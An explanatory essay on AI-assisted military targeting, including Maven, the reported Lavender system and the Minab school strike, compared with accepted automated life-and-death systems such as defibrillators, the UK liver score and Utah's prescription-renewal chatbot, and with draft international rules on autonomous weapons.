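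The main American targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The Pentagon gave it long-term status in March 2026, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

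In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, with most of their surveillance on the compound itself. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes how Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then ordered an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander made the decision to attack, but might not have known the vehicle was there without the software.

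### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armies had trouble with automated recommendations long before modern AI. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British military inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

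Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former soldier, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery received an order to ready its launchers but no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready. The officers seem to have thought the system would wait for their approval, when it would fire unless they stopped it.

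The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending in the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war. If each sortie had passed one Patriot battery, and the software had misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine true ones, making nearly a third of all alarms false. The board found that crews ran the system largely automatically and had learned to trust it. Relying on the software this way makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

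### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an account by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred results by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

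One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The usual check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters.

A tenth of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked, though nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked. Checking that each target was male would have caught few of these errors. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Most men in these groups would have passed. If one in ten of the wrong names belonged to a woman, the error-catch rate would be 10 per cent, and 3,330 wrong names would remain on the list. If the officers' account is accurate, relying on this check was de facto delegation.

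The army denied this in a statement to *The Guardian*, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the dispute is about what to call Lavender, since a database that combines intelligence on people can also be used to rank them. Records of which files each officer opened, and for how long, could show whether analysts examined each target, but the army has not published any.

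The anonymous officers told journalists that the Israeli army had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, and the army contradicted them. Later reporting has sometimes confused the two sources. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, attributes the officers' statement to the army.

Better checking would not have changed the army's other rules. The officers said that commanders accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. The army also disputes this. If the officers are right, people set the limit that allowed many of the deaths, and the software supplied thousands of targets to which that limit could apply.

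### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall had gone up by 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The school also had a website (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

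The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. The head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site. The Pentagon's investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by late November.

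A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe American forces hit the school and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found no evidence that the school had been used for military purposes. The mission blamed the United States for failing to update the school's entry in its targeting databases and failing to confirm that the building was a military objective, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). It considered this reckless, and Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its description of the failure to identify the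 school as "beyond mere negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

Bloomberg has given the most detailed account of how the school got on the target list, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven had cut it to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

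Those cuts were part of a wider change. In 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme, begun in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam (2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*) that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

### What AI contributed to the error

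The false label had been out of date for about ten years, and Maven did not create it. People made similar mistakes before such software existed. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA misidentified the building and military databases did not show that the embassy had moved. A slower process without Maven could also have put the Minab school on the list.

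But the software could have made the error harder to catch. If the officers checked Maven's recommendation against the same record it had used, their agreement was not independent confirmation. The school's website was independent evidence, but someone needed time and a reason to look for it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that officers had very little time to review targets.

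The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school. He is probably right, and Bloomberg's account, which describes Maven as informing a human process, doesn't contradict him. But a human could have made that decision through careful judgment, automation bias or rubber-stamping. The Pentagon has not published the records that could show which of these happened, such as records of what the approving officer saw and how often officers rejected Maven's other recommendations.

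The answer matters for preventing similar strikes, but it may not change who was responsible for this one. The mission based its finding of recklessness on the failure to check what the building was, which can happen whether software or a clerk compiled the list.

### Who defers to a military AI

Bloomberg's sources said that only some of Central Command's staff trusted Maven too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examines what makes some people more likely to do this. Its experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after seeing a suggestion. The researchers told some participants that the suggestion came from a human analyst and others that it came from an AI, and varied how competent they said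 the adviser was.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Whether people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

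The result suggests that a short training course might make a wary officer overconfident, but Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not test what happens when someone learns more. Their participants were members of the public, with no lives at stake. Officers know more about aircraft and face consequences for mistakes, which could make them more careful. But Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as soldiers often are. The participants also judged each aircraft before seeing the advice, which tends to make people defer to it less, whereas an officer may start from a finished target list.

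### Whether targeting software can protect civilians

The argument that targeting software can reduce civilian harm begins with the mistakes people make without it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, has spent years studying strikes that killed civilians. In a 2022 study for CNA, an American research organisation, Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski found that forces repeatedly mistook civilians for fighters or failed to notice civilians near a real target. Software could help with both problems. It could warn that someone has entered the blast area since the last check, or that a building marked as a barracks now has a playground. It can also compare every site on a list with recent images, which no team of analysts has time to do.

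Central Command adopted some of these ideas after Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and staff must do more to review and refresh planned targets before a strike.

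These changes address the mistake that Bloomberg described, because public sources can show that a record is out of date. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so the same false label may return unless a person fixes the entry. Officers may also look less carefully at sites that Maven has not flagged, as the British screening readers did with unmarked mammograms.

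Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The best-known evidence of Maven's benefits is about efficiency. A 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 people in an American army unit using Maven did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison does not measure how many targets were the right ones.

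Faster targeting can also increase total harm even if each strike becomes more accurate. Suppose a slower process selects 100 targets and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while software selects 1,000 and gets 1 per cent wrong. The error rate has halved, but forces now hit ten wrong sites instead of two. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign might end a war sooner and save lives overall. The war with Iran is poor evidence for that so far, since O'Connor reports that American commanders had mostly run out of listed targets by July, and the war was still going on in November.

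### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared strikes in Somalia before and after that date and found that civilian harm rose. She found no evidence that Maven reduced it. The partner version of the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), presents this as a challenge to advocates who say that the software makes targeting more accurate. The challenge is fair because those advocates have not produced field data showing a reduction in civilian harm, but the comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase.

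The war in Somalia changed in other ways at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of the country. By US Africa Command's count, American forces carried out 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. More strikes, or strikes under looser rules, could kill more civilians even without new software. Investigators also began to look more closely at civilian deaths in Somalia in these years, which can raise the recorded number even if the actual number stays the same.

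Counting deaths per strike would deal with the growth in strikes but not with the other changes, because the Pentagon has classified how many strikes Maven assisted. Suppose that strikes killed 0.10 civilians each on average before Maven and 0.15 afterwards, and that Maven assisted half of the later ones. The same average fits opposite conclusions:

| | Deaths per strike without Maven | Deaths per strike with Maven | Average |
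|---|---|---|---|
| If the looser rules had no effect | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| If the looser rules doubled deaths | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Maven doubled the number of deaths per strike in the first row and halved it in the second. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing which strikes Maven assisted and how the rules affected the others. The Pentagon could narrow the possibilities by releasing a list of the strikes Maven assisted. Even then, commanders may have used Maven mainly for harder or more urgent strikes, so a fair comparison would need to match strikes by type of target, place and rules of engagement.

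An exercise would give cleaner evidence and put nobody at risk. An army could collect several hundred sites whose current use it has confirmed, and give officers files in which some records are ten years out of date. It would randomly assign teams to work with or without the software, at the pace of a real campaign. Examiners would then count how many schools and clinics each team approved for attack, and how many real military sites it rejected. They could also have the software recommend attacking a few of the schools, to test whether officers catch planted errors.

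## Life-and-death decisions already left to machines and formulas

Targeting software alarms people because a machine's output may determine who dies. A literal ban on machines making life-and-death decisions would also cover defibrillators, the formula that ranks British patients for a liver, and the guns that protect warships from missiles. Most people accept these systems. They all depend on human choices, but usually ones made long before the emergency.

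### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers without pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without treatment. An electric shock from a defibrillator can let a normal rhythm resume. The external kind, found in stations and gyms, reads the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest. Its software measures features such as the rate and shape of the waves, and classifies the rhythm as treatable by a shock or not.

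A fully automatic defibrillator then warns everyone to stand back and gives the shock itself. A semi-automatic model asks a bystander to press a button. Pressing it is an approval step, but few bystanders could judge the heart rhythm, and on most public models the button does nothing unless the software has advised a shock. Both types delegate the diagnosis to the software. The button protects the rescuers, because a bystander can see whether somebody is touching the patient and the machine can't detect this.

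The American Heart Association set performance goals in 1997 for the software in automated external defibrillators. The software should recognise more than 90 per cent of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and advise a shock for fewer than 1 per cent of normal rhythms.

An implanted defibrillator treats the heart without anyone triggering it. A wire in the heart measures the time between beats, and if enough beats come faster than a set rate, the device tries rapid pacing or gives a shock. The patient may already be unconscious. Mistakes are fairly common because some harmless rhythms are also fast. In the MADIT II trial, 11.5 per cent of patients with the device had at least one unnecessary shock, which is painful and frightening but seldom fatal.

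A cardiologist chooses the heart rate at which an implanted defibrillator acts. In 2012 Arthur Moss and colleagues reported MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients that compared the usual threshold of 170 beats a minute with one of 200. Over about 17 months, 20 per cent of patients with the usual setting received unnecessary pacing or shocks, compared with 4 per cent of those with the higher one. The higher setting also cut the death rate by about half.

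### The UK liver score

Until 2018, donated livers in Britain went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the patient it thought had the greatest need. In March 2018, a national scheme began offering most livers donated after brain death to named patients instead, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Forty-Two Month Review*. Centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

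For each available liver, a computer scores the patients on the waiting list using 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, as NHS Blood and Transplant (2018) explains. The score estimates how much the patient would gain over the next five years:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The survival estimates come from two statistical models described in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the models from the national transplant registry and tested them on patients whose data had not been used to build them. Patients with certain unusual conditions, about a tenth of the list, have separate matching runs that rank them by waiting time.

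People chose the aim. A working group that began in 2013 was told to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. NHS Blood and Transplant records that the group recommended transplant benefit a year later. The group could have recommended giving each liver to the sickest patient, or to whoever would live longest with it.

The score counts only survival over the next five years, which can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3.9 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 2.4 without and 4.2 with. The older patient gains 1.8 years and the younger one 0.8, so the older patient gets the liver, even though the younger patient might gain 30 years over a lifetime and the older one 10. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made this criticism in 2024. In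 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

Whether to count years beyond the fifth is a moral question, and most patients would never have known that anyone had answered it. The formula's defenders can reply that it does what the working group wanted, since older patients are more likely to die while waiting. The scheme has since gone through a public review, and in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for a review of the age weighting, independent checks on the algorithm, and some consideration of quality of life.

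A surgeon can refuse a liver offered to a named patient because, for example, it is too fatty or the centre is busy with another transplant (PSC Support, *Liver Transplant Policy*). The offer then normally moves down the list, and the surgeon doesn't get to pick a different patient. The surgeon can therefore veto one transplant but has little say in the ranking. Patients can have errors in their records corrected, but they can challenge the weights used in the ranking only by campaigning to change the policy for everyone.

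### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, a radiologist read every scan.

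The maker tested the software on 900 people at ten clinics and compared its results with specialists' readings of more detailed images. The software detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7 per cent of those without. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 healthy people. A specialist would see those 84 and correct the mistake, but nobody would check the 13 until their next test. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for that test to help. An error threatens a patient's sight rather than their life, but the authorisation gave regulators a precedent for delegating a diagnosis entirely to software.

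### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting a chatbot renew prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI, signed an agreement with the chatbot's maker, Doctronic, in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The software checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. But the roughly 190 drugs on its list include blood thinners and a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and a mistake with these could kill a patient.

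Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) withdraws the doctors in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals, monthly |

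Only phase 1 has an approval step. From phase 2 on, a patient may have taken the drug before any doctor looks at the case, although patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time. The agreement also protects doctors from professional discipline if they are only the named prescriber and never deal with the patient. Utah therefore accepts in writing that the named prescriber may have had no part in the decision. Patients can still sue the company, so the named doctor is less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

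The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year, so the pilot needed an extension to continue beyond October 2026. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two supported 97 per cent of the AI's renewal recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor supported. In phase 3, a monthly sample would include only one or two of those 22, after the patients had received the drugs.

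These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors could agree with it and also be wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but this comparison has the same weakness. It also notes that an independent evaluation has begun. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to trick the system had found vulnerabilities.

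The agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's later pilots set minimums. A service that renews psychiatric drugs must reach more than 98 per cent agreement and then more than 99 before doctors reduce their oversight, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health, whose app has been allowed to issue first prescriptions for acne creams since autumn 2026, must reach 95 per cent agreement and cause no serious harm to patients (ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026)).

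In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's suspension. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason won't apply in phase 3, the phase that worried the board. Sara Gerke, a law professor, says in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that software like Doctronic's may still need the FDA's permission, because a state can waive only its own rules. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene against Doctronic, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

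### When nobody could act in time

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. The gun's radar tracks approaching objects, its computer calculates from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, and in automatic mode it opens fire by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. The crew mainly decides when to switch on automatic mode, though they can also order the gun to hold fire.

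The Phalanx, an automated gun that defends warships, carries risks whether it is active or on standby. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In 1991 the Phalanx on another American ship fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The two crew members ejected safely.

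Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness or become disoriented. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system called Auto GCAS, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is about a second and a half from becoming unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. The pilot can override it. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by staying out of the pilot's way and then avoiding collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment because pilots would switch it off if it kept interrupting them. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

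Airliners have a collision-avoidance system that instructs one of two converging crews to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots usually carry out the instruction themselves. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the system instructed a Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the other crew descended as the system instructed. The planes collided, and 71 people died. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it.

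### What separates accepted from contested cases

Lavender, the Israeli program that reportedly marked people as militants, is a useful comparison. Its row below is based on the anonymous officers' account, which the army disputes.

| System | Time to decide | Evidence on errors | Consent of those affected | Can a mistake be put right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds | Large trials | Yes | Usually |
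| Public defibrillator | A minute or two | Tests on recorded rhythms | Presumed | Usually |
| Liver score | Hours | Tests on past patients | Given without a real alternative | Not if a patient dies waiting |
| Eye test | Weeks | Trial at ten clinics | Yes | Usually, at the next test |
| Utah renewals | Days | Agreement with doctors | Yes | Often |
| Phalanx | Seconds | Tests and a few known accidents | None from anyone hit by mistake | No |
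| Auto GCAS | Under two seconds | Flight tests and service records | Pilots know and can override | Usually |
| Lavender | Hours or days | One sample, about 10 per cent wrong | No | No |

Whether a system singles out a person in order to harm or confine them seems to explain people's strongest objections better than whether it saves or takes life. This narrower test covers Lavender and scores used to detain defendants, but not the liver score, where harm to patients is unintended. Sorting systems by whether they save or take life separates a defibrillator from Lavender, but other cases are less clear. Giving a liver to one patient means withholding it from another, who may die, and the Phalanx can kill a pilot, though its normal target is a missile with nobody aboard.

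Speed explains why nobody asks for an approval step on a Phalanx, but not why decisions are left to the liver score or the eye test. Speed is also easy to misuse as an excuse. A missile's target has five seconds to respond because the missile is fast, whereas Cigna's doctors had about a second per claim because of how Cigna organised the work. The Patriot crews of 2003 did have little time, and their system still shot down friendly aircraft.

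A narrow task is easier to test, which counts in favour of the eye test and the defibrillator, but it does not guarantee safety. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX had one function, to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and after false readings it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash.

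The best defence of the liver score is that an accountable public body chose its aim and fixed its rules in advance. Critics could find the five-year limit and argue about it. Eric Loomis could not do the same with his risk score, because its formula was secret. But public rules can still be unfair for years before anyone notices, and Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had made it.

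*Measured error rates* matter only in combination with the consequences of an error. The eye test misses about 13 per cent of cases, a higher rate than the roughly 10 per cent of wrong names in Lavender's sample. It is still far more acceptable, because a patient it misses gets another test, while a mistaken killing can't be undone. *Reversibility* therefore determines how low the error rate has to be. It isn't an absolute requirement, since people accept the Phalanx, whose actions are irreversible, when the alternative is probably a sunk ship.

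Consent helps to justify the implanted defibrillator, which patients can have switched off near the end of life. But an unconscious stranger in a railway station has not consented to a shock from a public defibrillator, and hardly anyone thinks a bystander should withhold it. Consent seems to matter less when the machine acts for the person's own benefit.

No single one of these features sorts every case. Asking what a human would add at the moment of decision works better than most of them. A bystander knows nothing useful about heart rhythms, and an unconscious pilot can't pull up, but an analyst with an hour to read a file might discover that a suspect's phone used to belong to someone else. Prescription renewals are harder to place. Many are routine, but the American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

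## What the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would forbid

A treaty on autonomous weapons has to distinguish a ship's gun that shoots down missiles from a drone that hunts people. Diplomats in Geneva have worked on the wording for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text would still let a machine choose whom to kill, as long as the attack complied with the laws of war.

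### Which weapons count

The proposed rules come from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), whose Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, spent over two years revising a draft. The *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons for which an operator sets the parameters of the target. Without that clause, a state could argue that selecting "tanks" from a menu before launch was human intervention.

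An officer who approves each target in 20 seconds has intervened, so this definition leaves out software like Lavender, even if the anonymous officers' account of it is accurate. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted the same gap in an earlier draft. They warned that adding targeting software could reopen the debate over the definition and take the talks back to the start.

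The September version covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted it that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Under that test, a Patriot battery would seem to count even while its crew approves every shot, because the crew could switch it to automatic. The ship's gun would probably count too, since it can kill the crew of an aircraft.

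In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that the word "capable" could also cover sensors and software that merely might feed data to an autonomous weapon. If an army connected its targeting software to drones that can attack by themselves, the software might become part of the weapon and need a legal review. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the diplomats intended this.

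The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that military personnel have picked out. A system that looks for any tank in an area is autonomous, but a munition sent against a particular tank formation apparently isn't, even if it chooses among the tanks. CNAS (2021) describes an American example, a missile designed to release six smaller munitions over a group of targets, where each munition would find its own armoured vehicle. In that case a person does decide what to attack, but the decision is weaker if buses have replaced the tanks by the time the missile arrives.

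### Conditions in place of a ban

The December draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians. The laws of war already restrict all weapons in these ways, so the prohibitions add little for a state that takes its existing duties seriously.

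The rest of the draft is about control. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without a human;
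- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. A commander could satisfy most of them before launch and have no further part in the attack, much as a cardiologist sets the heart rate at which an implanted defibrillator acts. Measures taken before launch can still limit the damage. Suppose a commander sends out ten drones that can each attack once, and their software picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. The expected number of wrong attacks is 0.5. If software with the same error rate proposes 1,000 targets to officers, who catch a tenth of its errors, they will approve 45 wrong strikes. The draft would cap the drone operation but wouldn't apply to the one in which officers approve the targets.

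The draft also asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but only in connection with autonomous weapons. People who plan or supervise attacks by such weapons can trust them too much, but the best-known reports of excessive trust in military AI concern officers who approved targets one by one, and the clause doesn't cover those officers.

Negotiators cut the text further before adopting it. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. The chair dropped a paragraph on these matters because some delegations thought "shall" implied a treaty, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text in *UN Talks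 on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Negotiators also removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability and explainability, though the final version still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment.

### The Red Cross proposal

In a June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area, duration, scale and the situations in which armies use them.

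In August the ICRC (2026) asked the expert group to add the ban on targeting humans, along with a rule restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A warship or a tank is military by nature, but a house becomes a lawful target only because of its location or its current or planned use, and those facts can change within an hour. The rule would therefore bar autonomous weapons from attacking the targets whose legal status depends most on up-to-date information.

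The ban on targeting people depends on what a weapon is designed to detect, although someone may die either way. A drone that recognises tanks could lawfully kill the four people inside one, but a drone that recognises soldiers would be illegal even if it never made a mistake. The practical case for this distinction, which may seem arbitrary, is that a tank is easier to identify than a fighter, who may look like a farmer or be trying to surrender. The distinction also fits the pattern that people object most to machines that single out a person for harm.

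The proposal would not have forbidden the use of Lavender or the Minab strike, because a human reportedly approved the attacks in both cases. An army could also evade the proposed rules by adding a human who approves every attack.

### Killings without an operator in Ukraine

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two reports of autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine. In the earlier one, a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut about two years ago and killed at least two combatants. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified the targets. He was in a position to know, but a manufacturer also benefits from being known for building the first such weapon. Video of an explosion could not confirm or refute his claim, because a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a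 program steers the drone.

The second case has better evidence. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. That is good evidence that nobody controlled the drone in its last moments, but it doesn't show that the software chose to attack those people. Their deaths look more like the result of a crash.

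In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone capable of autonomous attack to pursue retreating fighters. Many headlines went further than the panel, which did not establish that the drone had killed anyone by itself.

The results below are one reading of how the rules apply to these cases. The texts are short and partly untested, and a court could read them differently.

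| Attack | Does the September text count it as an autonomous weapon? | Would the Red Cross additions forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves a name from a list in 20 seconds | No | No |
| Ship's gun fires by itself at a missile | Probably | No |
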